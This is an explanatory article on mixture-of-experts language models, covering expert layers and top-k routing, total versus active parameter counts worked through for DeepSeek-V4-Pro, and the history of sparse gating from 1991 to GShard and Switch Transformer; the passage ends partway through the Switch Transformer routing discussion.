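# Mixture-of-experts language models: architectures, history and the efficiency of sparse activation

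## What is a mixture-of-experts language model?

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that predicts text and has, in most or all of its layers, many parallel sub-networks called experts. It runs only a few of them for any given piece of text, so it can store far more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) than it computes with at any moment. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) reports that its open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process any one piece of text. Herbst, Wermter and Lee note in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) that such designs have become the dominant choice for scaling up large language models.

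### Tokens, loss and layers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The training text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

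A language model is trained to predict the next token. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The loss at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one gives zero. Assigning equal probability to all 50,257 entries in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. The average over many positions is the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure for comparing architectures. Backpropagation, the standard training method, computes which way to shift each parameter to reduce the loss.

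Nearly all current language models are Transformers, stacks of layers with the same basic build. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers (7,168 of them in DeepSeek-V4-Pro), and every layer updates that vector twice. Attention comes first and brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward network (FFN) follows and transforms each token's vector on its own, without reference to its neighbours. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

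new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, and those scores become the probabilities.

The inside of the feed-forward network matters here because it is the part that experts replace. In most recent models it has three matrices. Herbst and colleagues write it as

h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), output = W_down h

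where x is the token's vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first two matrices take x from the model's width to an inner width, and the third brings it back. With width d and inner width f, the network has 3 × d × f parameters. In a typical dense model, one that uses all its layer weights on every token, f is about four times d. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, works out that attention then holds about a quarter of a layer's parameters and the feed-forward network the other three quarters. So most of the weights sit in the part of the layer that treats tokens separately, where two tokens can use different weights without disturbing each other.

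### What a parameter costs

A model's parameter count almost directly determines how much computation it takes to run. When a matrix multiplies a vector, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass, the computation that produces a prediction, takes 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass with two more matrix products of the same size. One computes the correction to the weights, and the other carries the error signal back to earlier layers. Together they take 4 FLOPs per parameter per token, bringing the total for training to 6.

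Kaplan and colleagues used this rule for dense models, where every parameter counts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, already applied it to active parameters, those that a given token uses. Its table of training costs enters the older model T5 at half its size, because T5 has two halves and each token passes through only one. For expert models the same substitution gives

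training FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The rule omits the compute attention uses to compare tokens with each other, because those comparisons involve no weights. For a typical dense model, *How To Scale Your Model* puts this compute at T/(8d) of the compute for the weights, where T is the length of the text in tokens and d is the model's width. At a width of about 8,000, the two are equal only when the text reaches about 64,000 tokens. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open model for code, counts half as much compute for the comparisons, since a token attends only to what precedes it. The rule is close enough for training on short passages.

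### The expert layer

An expert layer leaves attention alone and puts n feed-forward networks, E₁ to Eₙ, where a dense layer has one. A router picks the ones that run. In its common form the router is a single small matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector x gives each expert a score, and the k experts with the highest scores form the selected set. This is top-k routing. The output of the layer is

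y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. The weights usually come from a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the layer runs only the first two experts. Some models use 0.64 and 0.24 directly, while others rescale them to 0.73 and 0.27 so that they add up to one.

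Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) wrote the layer in essentially this form in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. Their sum runs over all n experts, but every unselected expert has a weight of zero, so the model can skip its computation. All of the reduction in computation comes from skipping these experts. Because the weights multiply the experts' outputs, a small change in a weight changes the loss, so backpropagation can train the router along with the experts.

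NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a guide to the chipmaker's training software, divides the work of the layer into four stages: route, dispatch, compute and combine. With attention in front, one token's path through one layer looks like this:

1. Attention adds its update to the token's vector, as in a dense model.
2. The router computes a score for every expert, keeps the top k and turns their scores into weights.
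3. Large models spread their experts over many chips. The software groups the tokens by expert and sends a copy of each vector to the chips that hold its selected experts.
4. Each selected expert applies its three matrices. The remaining experts do no work for this token, though they may well be processing others from the same batch.
5. The outputs travel back, and the layer adds them up according to their weights. If the model has a shared expert, one that runs on every token, its output joins the sum. The layer then adds the result to the token's vector.

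The next layer has its own experts and router, so it makes a new selection for each token. Two tokens from the same sentence can go through different experts, and so can the same word in two contexts, as ElKady, Radwan and Raza explain in *Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

### Total and active parameters

A dense model's size can be given as one parameter count, but an expert model needs two: total parameters, which are all the weights it stores, and active parameters, which are those it uses to process one token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that has eight experts per layer and selects two for each token. It has 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. Adding experts without selecting more per token increases the total but barely changes the active count.

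The computation a mixture-of-experts model does for each token depends on its active parameters, but its memory use depends on its total parameters, because the router may choose any expert for the next token and all of them must be available. Mixtral thus computes roughly like a 13-billion-parameter model but takes up as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter one. Training widens this memory gap in absolute terms, because gradients and optimizer state must also be stored for every expert. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that designing a model with more experts adds negligible computation but increases the memory it needs.

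Two ratios describe how sparsely a model uses its parameters. The activation ratio is active parameters divided by total parameters, about 28% for Mixtral. Sparsity is the number of routed experts in a layer (those the router chooses among) divided by the number selected for each token. Mixtral has a sparsity of 4.

### Counting DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a much sparser model, and DeepSeek has published enough of its dimensions to calculate both parameter counts. It has 61 layers, all with experts, and a width of 7,168. Each expert has an inner width of 3,072, so its three matrices hold 3 × 7,168 × 3,072, or 66.1 million, parameters. Each layer contains 384 routed experts and one shared expert, and the model uses six routed experts and the shared one for each token.

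The whole model therefore has 385 × 61 = 23,485 experts, which hold about 1.55 trillion parameters. Each token runs through 7 × 61 = 427 of them, which hold about 28 billion. The published figures are 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active per token, so the experts leave about 21 billion of the active parameters unaccounted for.

Most of it is attention. The model has 128 attention heads per layer, each 512 numbers wide. The matrices that feed them and merge their outputs have a little over 300 million parameters per layer, or about 19 billion in all, and every token uses all of them. The table of input vectors and the output matrix, each with an entry for every item in the vocabulary, together add 1.9 billion parameters, and the routers add 0.2 billion.

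| Component | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 1,547 | 24.2 |
| Shared experts | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Attention | 19 | 19 |
| Input table and output matrix | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Routers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | about 1,570 | about 49 |
| Published figure | 1,600 | 49 |

Attention accounts for just over 1% of the model's parameters but almost 40% of those it uses on each token. The activation ratio, the share of all parameters used on each token, is about 3%, even though fewer than 2% of the routed experts run (a sparsity of 64).

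These figures can shift a little depending on what is counted. A token reads only one row of the input table, and leaving the table out would lower the active count by 0.9 billion. Totals vary more. NVIDIA lists the earlier DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion parameters, which includes 14 billion in an add-on module that predicts a further token ahead; the total without the module is 671 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has such a module. If it is built like one more layer, it holds about 26 billion parameters, and the published total of 1.6 trillion is consistent with either including or excluding it.

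By the FLOP rule, processing one token in one expert takes 132 million FLOPs, twice the expert's parameter count. Excluding comparisons between tokens, the whole model takes about 98 billion FLOPs per token for a forward pass and about 294 billion for a training step. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 10²⁵ FLOPs. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need about 33 times as many FLOPs to train on the same text.

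### What an expert is not

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts language model is a feed-forward network within a layer, not a complete language model. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters, rather than the 56 billion that eight separate 7-billion-parameter models would have, because only its feed-forward networks exist in eight versions and everything else exists once. An expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes in 7,168 numbers and returns 7,168 numbers. It has no vocabulary or attention, so it cannot read or write a sentence by itself. The selection of experts changes from token to token and from layer to layer, so no single expert answers a question. A layer that selects six of 384 routed experts has about 4.3 trillion possible selections.

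The word "expert" has more than one meaning in the field. DeepSeek, for example, also uses it for complete models that it trained separately for mathematics, coding and other subjects, and then used to train the final model. These models are unrelated to the expert layers.

Any specialisation among the experts arises during training, and developers do not assign them subjects such as biology or law. Shazeer and colleagues gave all their experts the same architecture and trained them jointly with the router. The resulting division of labour need not follow academic subjects. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral used its experts in very similar proportions on scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts. Herbst and colleagues examined hundreds of experts in newer models and described narrower roles, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

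### The efficiency claim

Kaplan and colleagues found that a dense model's loss falls steadily as its parameter count grows. With enough data and training, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Each added parameter also adds 6 FLOPs of computation per training token. Expert layers allow a model to have more parameters without a proportional increase in compute, because each token uses only some of them. The efficiency claim is that parameters still lower the loss even if they are unused on most tokens. Experiments can test whether a sparse model reaches a lower loss than a dense one with the same training compute, or the same loss with less compute.

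NVIDIA credits recent mixture-of-experts models with "order-of-magnitude reductions in training cost" compared with dense models of equal quality. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that greater sparsity consistently makes training more efficient, provided the model sees no text twice.

The saving also depends on which dense model is used for comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does about 33 times less computation per token than a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but this ratio follows from the parameter counts alone, regardless of the quality of either model. It does about as much computation per token as a dense model with 49 billion parameters, but has about 33 times as many parameters to store. A saving therefore means little unless we know what the two models had in common, such as FLOPs, memory, training text or chip hours.

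## How did sparsely activated expert layers develop between 2013 and 2017?

The mixture of experts dates from 1991, and its original form saved no computation. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) wanted to stop subtasks from interfering with each other when one network learns them all. Several small networks receive the same input, and a gating network, the forerunner of today's router, gives each of them a softmax weight. The error to minimise is Σ pᵢ ‖d − oᵢ‖², where d is the desired output, oᵢ the output of expert i and pᵢ its weight. Each expert has to produce the whole answer, so the experts compete instead of correcting each other's mistakes. With a refined version of this error, mixtures of four or eight experts learned to distinguish four vowels in about 1,100 passes through the data. Ordinary networks of similar size needed 2,200 to 2,400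 passes and reached the same 90% accuracy on new speakers. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with weights close to zero. In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, Jordan and Jacobs (1994) arranged the gates in a tree. Their 16 experts learned the dynamics of a simulated robot arm in 35 passes, while an ordinary network took 5,500 but reached a slightly lower final error. Both designs use soft gating, in which every expert runs on every input and the weights only determine how much each output counts.

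### Expert layers inside a deep network

In these early systems the mixture was the whole model. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, made it a layer, and stacked two such layers with a separate router for each:

z₁ = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), z₂ = Σ g′ⱼ(z₁) E′ⱼ(z₁)

A final linear layer and a softmax turn z₂ into class probabilities. Each expert is one matrix followed by a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two layers of four experts contain eight small networks but allow 16 combinations, and that number grows exponentially with depth.

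The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with every image shifted at random by up to four pixels in each direction. The two layers' experts specialised differently, though nothing in the training objective required it. First-layer experts specialised by the digit's position and were used about equally for all ten digits, while second-layer experts specialised by the digit, regardless of its position. Eigen and colleagues called them "where" and "what" experts.

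The largest model misclassified 1.42% of the test images, more than a version with only one expert in the second layer (1.33%) or a conventional network with the same total number of parameters (1.30%). The mixture made more test errors than the version with one second-layer expert at two of the four sizes tested, but fewer training errors at three of the four, which suggests overfitting.

In the second experiment, a model with four experts in the first layer and 16 in the second classified about a million short speech samples into 40 phonemes. Its training error was 42%, compared with 47% for a model with a single second-layer expert, but both had a test error of 55%. The choice of second-layer expert depended little on the choice in the first layer, so the model used many different combinations of experts.

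None of this reduced the computation. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the model has to compute every expert in both sums. Eigen and colleagues wrote that reducing the computation would require keeping only the top few experts, and left that for later work.

They also ran into a problem that has recurred in expert layers ever since. Experts that happened to do well on the first few examples received larger weights, so they learned faster and received still larger weights, until they crowded out the rest. To prevent this, they imposed a hard limit during training. The software kept a running total of each expert's weights, and whenever a total exceeded the average by more than a set margin, it gave that expert a weight of zero on the current example. They removed the limit for the last phase of training.

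### Training through a discrete choice

Expert layers are a form of conditional computation, which means running only part of a network, chosen for each example. A model can skip the part a gate controls only when the gate outputs exactly zero, and gates that do this are hard to train. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) studied this difficulty. In the paper's basic version, a gating unit computes a score a, then outputs h = 1 with probability σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and h = 0 otherwise.

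Backpropagation uses the derivative of the loss with respect to *a*. A slight change in *a* almost never flips a sampled *h* from 0 to 1, so this derivative is zero nearly everywhere and the gate receives no training signal. The paper compares several ways to train the gate despite this.

One is REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It tries a random choice, observes the loss L, and estimates the gradient as

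ĝ = (h − σ(a)) × L

This estimate is correct on average. If L₁ is the loss with the gate open and L₀ is the loss with it closed, the expected loss is σL₁ + (1 − σ)L₀, and its derivative with respect to a is σ(1 − σ)(L₁ − L₀). The estimate equals (1 − σ)L₁ with probability σ and −σL₀ with probability 1 − σ, so its average is also σ(1 − σ)(L₁ − L₀).

A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the gate opens with probability 0.1, and the loss is 1 when it is open and 2 when it is closed. The true gradient is −0.09, so a should rise. REINFORCE gives −0.2 nine times out of ten and +0.9 the tenth time, which pushes a in the wrong direction. Subtracting a constant from L leaves the average estimate unchanged and can reduce the scatter. The best constant here is 1.1, which makes both estimates exactly −0.09. A real network has thousands of gates, and the random states of the others also affect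 L, so some noise remains whatever the constant.

The other main method is the straight-through estimator, which Geoffrey Hinton suggested in a 2012 lecture. The forward pass uses the hard 0 or 1. The backward pass treats the threshold as if it had passed its input along unchanged, so it uses the gradient for the output h as the gradient for the input a. The resulting gradient is wrong even on average. It has the right sign with one layer of gates, but may not with several.

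Bengio and colleagues also proposed a compromise, the noisy rectifier, which outputs max(0, *a* + noise). The output is zero for most inputs, but the noise occasionally raises it above zero, and an ordinary gradient can then move *a* up or down. Shazeer and colleagues later compared their own router to the noisy rectifier.

The experiment again used MNIST, with a layer of 2,000 hidden units, each with a gating unit constrained to be active about 10% of the time. The straight-through estimator had the weakest theoretical basis but gave the lowest test error, 1.39%, compared with 1.87% for the noisy rectifier and 1.89% for REINFORCE. A smaller network, with 200 hidden units and 200 gates, reached 1.92%. All the estimators could therefore train a gate.

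The saving in this experiment was small, though, even in theory. The gates had their own hidden layer of 400 units. Judging by the layer sizes, computing the gates took about 1.1 million multiplications per image, compared with 1.6 million for the full layer of 2,000 hidden units. Computing the gates and a tenth of the full layer therefore takes only about a fifth less work than computing the whole layer. Gating saves more when each gate controls much more computation than it takes to compute the gate.

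### Skipping units, matrices and blocks

*Low-Rank Approximations for Conditional Feedforward Computation in Deep Neural Networks* (Davis and Arel, 2013) presents a method for skipping unneeded computation without learned gates. In a network with rectifiers, a unit outputs zero whenever its input sum is negative, so the exact value of that sum isn't needed. The method approximates each weight matrix W with a product of two thin matrices, UV, which takes less computation to apply, and uses the product only to predict the sign of each sum. The network then computes only the units whose predicted sum is positive.

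On MNIST, sign estimators of rank 50, 35 and 25 in the three hidden layers raised the error from 1.40% to 1.43%. On photographs of house numbers, a harder task, the most accurate estimator raised the error from 9.31% to 9.67%, and the crudest raised it to 19.40%. The gain in speed was theoretical, because the prototype computed every unit and then set the unwanted ones to zero. The method also approximates an existing dense network, so it can reduce the computation that network needs but adds no capacity.

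Cho and Bengio (2014) aimed to increase capacity in *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning*. They started from decision trees, in which N yes-or-no questions can select one of 2ᴺ leaves, so that stored parameters can vastly outnumber computing steps. They proposed taking k bits from a layer's input, for instance by checking whether each of k numbers exceeds a threshold, and using the bit pattern to look up the layer's weights. Ten bits would give 1,024 alternative weight matrices with roughly the computation needed to multiply by one.

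Because each matrix is trained on only a small share of the examples, it may overfit to them. To counter this, Cho and Bengio added up weights along a path through a tree. A general matrix is trained on every example, the first bit selects a correction trained on about half of them, and each further bit adds a more specialised correction. They suggested that the bits themselves might not need training if they already divided the inputs reasonably well. The paper has no experiments.

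Bengio, Bacon and colleagues at McGill University measured running times in *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015). They divided each hidden layer into blocks of units and used REINFORCE to train a small policy that switched whole blocks on or off for each input. Policies trained on prediction error alone were not useful because they tended to switch on too many blocks or stop using some of them early on. The group therefore added three penalties. The first kept each block active on a target share of the examples, the second kept the share of active blocks near the target on each example, and the third encouraged each block's activity to vary between examples.

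On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the gated network matched the 49.7% error of an ordinary network and processed the test images in 2.0 seconds instead of 8.3. On images of house numbers, its best error was 7.3% with a run time of 10.2 seconds, compared with 9.1% and 16.8 seconds for the ordinary network. On MNIST, its 2.3% error fell between those of an ordinary network of the same size (1.9%) and one with the same amount of computation (2.8%), but the matrices were too small for skipping part of the computation to save time. The timings come from a single processor core, and training took 1.5 to 3 times longer than usual. Gating therefore sped up small models only after they were trained, whereas the computation needed for training limited the size of large models.

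### Noisy top-k routing

Shazeer and colleagues focused on training. They put their expert layer, whose basic equation appears in the previous section, into language models built from LSTM layers (long short-term memory, a kind of recurrent network that reads text one position at a time and carries a state forward). The standard model places the expert layer between two LSTM layers, and all three are 512 numbers wide. Each expert has about a million parameters and one hidden layer of 1,024 rectified units. Four experts process each word.

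The router adds random noise before it makes its selection:

H(x)ᵢ = (x · W_g)ᵢ + ε × softplus((x · W_noise)ᵢ)

G(x) = softmax(KeepTopK(H(x), k))

The first term is expert i's score before noise is added. In the second, ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) keeps the scale of the noise positive. The matrix W_noise is trained, so the amount of noise can differ by expert and by input. KeepTopK keeps the k highest scores and replaces the others with minus infinity, so the softmax gives those experts a weight of exactly zero.

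This gives the skipping that soft gating lacked, and it needs neither REINFORCE nor the straight-through trick. The choice of the top k is still a hard step with no useful derivative, but the weights of the chosen experts carry a gradient back to the router. If y is the layer's output, the derivative of the loss with respect to a chosen expert's score works out as

∂L/∂Hᵢ = gᵢ × (∂L/∂y) · (Eᵢ(x) − y)

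Training thus raises an expert's score if moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would lower the loss. Only the experts that ran are compared, so an expert outside the top k gets no such signal on that word, though the noise will sometimes bring it into the top k. With k = 1, the single weight is always 1, so Eᵢ(x) equals y and the gradient is zero, which is why the paper specifies k greater than 1.

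A tiny change in the input x can swap one expert for another and change the output abruptly. Shazeer and colleagues called these discontinuities "theoretically scary" but observed no problems from them in practice.

"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" (2017) used two levels of routing for very large numbers of experts. A first router picked two groups of experts, and a second router inside each chosen group picked two experts, so four experts ran in total.

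### Two losses for balance

Without a constraint, the router kept sending inputs to the same few experts, as Eigen and colleagues had seen. Shazeer and colleagues replaced the earlier hard limit with two penalties added to the training loss.

The importance of an expert is the sum of its router weights over a batch. The importance loss is

L_importance = w_importance × CV(Importance)²

where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is zero when all experts have equal importance.

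Equal importance does not guarantee equal work. An expert that receives 10 words with a weight of 0.9 has the same importance as one that receives 90 words with a weight of 0.1, yet the second has nine times as much to compute. The quantity to equalise is the number of words, but a count moves in whole steps and has no gradient. The noise provides a way round this. For each word and expert, one can calculate the probability that the expert would make the top k if its own noise were drawn again:

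P(x, i) = Φ( ((x · W_g)ᵢ − tᵢ) / softplus((x · W_noise)ᵢ) )

Here tᵢ is the k-th highest noisy score among the other experts, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Summing P over the batch gives a smooth estimate of the expert's load. The load loss is again a constant times the squared coefficient of variation, here of the experts' loads. Both router matrices start at zero, so noise alone spreads the first words evenly across the experts while the penalties take effect.

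In a model with 256 experts trained without either loss, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load and perplexity was 39.8. Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction loss, here per word, so lower is better. With both losses, the busiest expert carried 1.14 times the average load and perplexity fell to 35.6. Either loss alone lowered perplexity by about as much, but with only the importance loss, the busiest expert still carried 1.47 times the average load. The imbalance had worsened predictions as well as hardware efficiency. Later models simplified or replaced these losses.

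### Obstacles on real hardware

Shazeer and colleagues blamed the modest results of earlier conditional computation largely on computer hardware. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks, are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, where the next operation depends on a condition. The team therefore made each decision cover a large amount of arithmetic by using experts with a million parameters or more. Routing among 256 such experts raised the model's computation only from 8.4 to 8.6 million multiply-adds per word.

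Giving each expert a large enough batch was a harder problem. A GPU has to load an expert's weights whether it applies them to one word or to a thousand, so it works efficiently only on many words at once. If each of b words goes to k of n experts, an expert receives about kb/n words on average, so its share shrinks as experts are added. With 300,000 words in a batch and four of 4,096 experts per word, the average is about 290. If 16 GPUs split that batch and each ran its own copies of the experts, each copy would receive only about 18 words.

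Two measures kept the number of words per expert high in each batch. First, each GPU had its own copy of the LSTM layers and the router and worked on its own sentences, but the cluster held only one copy of each expert, which received words from all the GPUs. Doubling the number of GPUs could then double both the number of experts and the total batch size, while each expert still received the same number of words. This arrangement is an early form of expert parallelism. Second, the expert layer sat between the LSTM layers and outside their recurrence, so it could process all positions in a passage as one batch after the lower layer had finished.

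Sending words to experts on other GPUs puts a load on the network. A GPU cluster may do thousands of operations in the time it takes to transmit one number, so an expert must do that much work on each number it receives or returns. For an expert with one hidden layer, the ratio of computation to traffic equals the width of that layer. Shazeer and colleagues therefore used hidden layers of 1,024 to 8,192 units, and could raise the ratio by widening them.

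Recomputing the experts' hidden activations during the backward pass, instead of storing them, and compressing the optimizer's state saved enough memory to fit up to a billion parameters on one GPU.

Most of the sparse models still ran slower than the dense comparison models of equal computation, at 0.74 to 0.90 trillion operations per second on each GPU compared with 1.07 to 1.29 trillion.

### Language modelling at equal computation

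Earlier experiments had used image collections of at most 600,000 examples, too few to train billions of parameters, so Shazeer and colleagues turned to text. They used a public benchmark of 829 million words of news and an internal Google News collection, and trained the models on 100 billion words of the latter. All the models in the table do between 8 and 10 million multiply-adds per word, excluding the output layer. The dense model has four LSTM layers and no experts. Parameter counts exclude the input embeddings and output layer.

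| Experts | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity, public benchmark | Perplexity, Google News, 10 billion words | Perplexity, Google News, 100 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 8.4 | 46.0 | 54.5 | 47.0 |
| 32 | 38 | 39.7 | 48.5 | 40.4 |
| 256 | 273 | 36.0 | 42.8 | 35.3 |
| 1,024 | 1,079 | 34.6 | 40.3 | 32.7 |
| 4,096 | 4,303 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 30.9 |
| 16,384 | 17,201 | – | 38.2 | 29.7 |
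| 65,536 | 68,791 | – | 38.2 | 28.9 |
| 131,072 | 137,578 | – | 39.8 | 29.2 |

Adding parameters that most words don't use lowered the loss. A control model with four experts, all always active, scored 45.0 on the public benchmark, about the same as the dense models. The improvement therefore came from having more experts to choose from, not from the router or the layer's shape.

Adding experts brought diminishing returns, and the gains depended on the amount of training data. On the public benchmark, going from 1,024 to 4,096 experts gained only half a point. On Google News, the best sparse model beat the dense one by 30% after 10 billion words and by 39% after 100 billion. With four of 65,536 experts active, sparsity was about 16,000, compared with 64 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Doubling the number of experts worsened perplexity, possibly because the layer had become too sparse, according to the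 paper. It also cut the speed to 0.30 trillion operations per second, because the batch had not grown with the cluster and each expert received fewer than 80 words at a time.

The 39% needs context because the dense model was tiny for so much text. A simple table of five-word sequences, built from slightly more text, beat it with a score of 45.3. A comparison of models that use more computation per word is more informative. The best published LSTM for the public benchmark used 151 million multiply-adds per word and reached 34.7 after ten passes through the data. A sparse model with 143 million reached 28.0 and trained in 47 hours on 32 GPUs, compared with 59 hours for the LSTM. Differences in training method probably explain little of this gap, because when Shazeer and colleagues retrained a smaller published LSTM with their own method, its score only changed from 45.0 to 44.7.

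The sparse model with 4,096 experts slightly beat the large LSTM's ten-pass score with 6% of the computation per word. It used about 13% of the GPU-hours (15 hours on 16 GPUs against 59 hours on 32). This share is higher than 6% because the sparse model ran more slowly on its chips and because the 6% excludes the output layer, which requires a lot of computation with a vocabulary of nearly 800,000 words. The large LSTM improved to 30.6 when trained for 100 passes, a score that the 4,096-expert model did not reach in its ten.

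### Translation

For translation, Shazeer and colleagues modified GNMT, then Google's LSTM-based translation system. They cut its encoder from nine LSTM layers to three and its decoder from eight to two, and added an expert layer to each. The largest version had 2,048 experts per expert layer and 8.7 billion parameters, compared with GNMT's 278 million, but it used 85 million multiply-adds per word piece, down from 214 million.

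On a standard English-to-French test, the mixture-of-experts model scored 40.56 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while GNMT scored 39.22, or 39.92 after additional training by reinforcement learning. On English to German, it scored 26.03 against GNMT's 24.91. On Google's own English-to-French data, it scored one point higher than GNMT after a sixth of the training time. The model produced better translations than GNMT, a dense system, with less computation, but the experts were not the only difference because the LSTM layers had also changed.

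The single-pair models used a different router, because Google's infrastructure then ran faster when all experts had batches of the same size. Each expert received a fixed number of the highest-scoring words in the batch, so the load was exactly equal. A finished model may have no large batch to rank, so during training it also had to learn a threshold score for each expert to use instead of the ranking.

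The experts often developed grammatical specialisations. One encoder expert responded to the word "a" in phrases like "plays a central" and "plays a critical", and another responded to words about speed, such as "rapid", "swift" and "quick".

The last experiment trained one model on twelve language pairs. A single dense GNMT trained this way had done worse than twelve separate GNMTs, which together have twelve times as many parameters. The sparse model used about half as much computation as the multilingual GNMT and had 19% lower perplexity. It scored higher than the multilingual GNMT on every pair except English to Korean, where it scored 1.8 points lower. On eight pairs it also beat the GNMT trained only on that pair. Shazeer and colleagues attributed the Korean result to severe overtraining, because the training mix repeated a small number of examples from the rarer pairs many times.

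## What did the first sparse Transformers show?

Between 2020 and 2022, Google researchers moved expert layers from LSTMs into the Transformer and trained four influential systems: GShard, Switch Transformer, GLaM and ST-MoE. Each beat dense models that used about as much computation per token, or more. But the sparse models also stored many times more parameters, and their lead was less consistent on practical tasks than in training loss. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) traces the first expert layers in a Transformer to Mesh TensorFlow, a 2018 software library that came with no language results.

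### GShard: translation from 100 languages

GShard is software that splits one model across thousands of chips. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) used it to train Transformers that translate 100 languages into English. Expert layers replace every second feed-forward network in both the encoder, which reads the source text, and the decoder, which writes the translation. Each expert is as large as the network its layer replaces.

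Each token goes to at most two experts. The router rescales the top two weights to add up to one, then uses the second expert with a probability of twice its weight, so a second expert with a weight of 0.1 runs a fifth of the time. Each expert has a capacity, which limits how many tokens it can process from a batch. If both of a token's experts are full, the token skips the layer.

The sparse models were compared with two dense baselines. One was a set of 100 small models, each for a single language pair, and the other was a 96-layer model for all the languages. The 96-layer model was trained on the same data as the sparse models and on about as many tokens, roughly a trillion. In the table, a core-year is one core of a Google TPU chip running for a year.

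| Model | Layers | Parameters (billions) | TPU core-years | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single-pair models | – | 100 × 0.4 | 29 | 30.8 |
| Dense, all languages | 96 | 2.3 | 235.5 | 36.9 |
| 128 experts | 12 | 12.5 | 1.9 | 36.7 |
| 512 experts | 12 | 50 | 4.9 | 40.0 |
| 2,048 experts | 12 | 200 | 7.5 | 41.3 |
| 128 experts | 36 | 37 | 6.1 | 39.0 |
| 512 experts | 36 | 150 | 15.5 | 43.7 |
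| 2,048 experts | 36 | 600 | 22.4 | 44.3 |

The largest model trained in four days on 2,048 cores. The dense model took about six weeks on the same number of cores and scored 7.4 points lower.

Sparse activation explains only a small part of this tenfold difference in chip time. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists 1.5 billion active parameters for the 600-billion-parameter model, so the dense model did only about one and a half times as much arithmetic per token. Most of the remaining difference must come from how efficiently the two models ran. The dense model used GPipe, an older system that splits a model into consecutive stages, which can leave chips idle. The quality gain is stronger evidence for expert layers, because the better model also did less arithmetic.

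The returns from adding experts diminished quickly. At 12 layers, going from 128 to 512 experts added 3.3 points, and going to 2,048 added another 1.3. Extra experts mostly helped languages with plenty of training text. On languages with little text, the dense model beat the 12-layer model with 128 experts, although the two models' average scores were almost equal. Lepikhin and colleagues suggest that languages with little data benefit from sharing parameters with the others, and a dense model shares all of them. The group also trained a 60-layer version with a trillion parameters, but left out its results because of numerical problems.

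### One expert per token

Shazeer and colleagues' router needed at least two experts per token, because a lone expert always had a weight of 1 and so gave it no gradient. Fedus and colleagues got by with one by applying the softmax to all the experts before the selection instead of after it, and keeping the winner's weight as it is:

y = pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the winner's weight is 0.64, and it still depends on all four scores. If hᵢ is the winner's score, the derivative of the loss is

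∂L/∂hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × (∂L/∂y) · Eᵢ(x)

This is generally nonzero. Training raises the chosen expert's score when a larger contribution from that expert would lower the loss, even though the layer never compares two experts' outputs.

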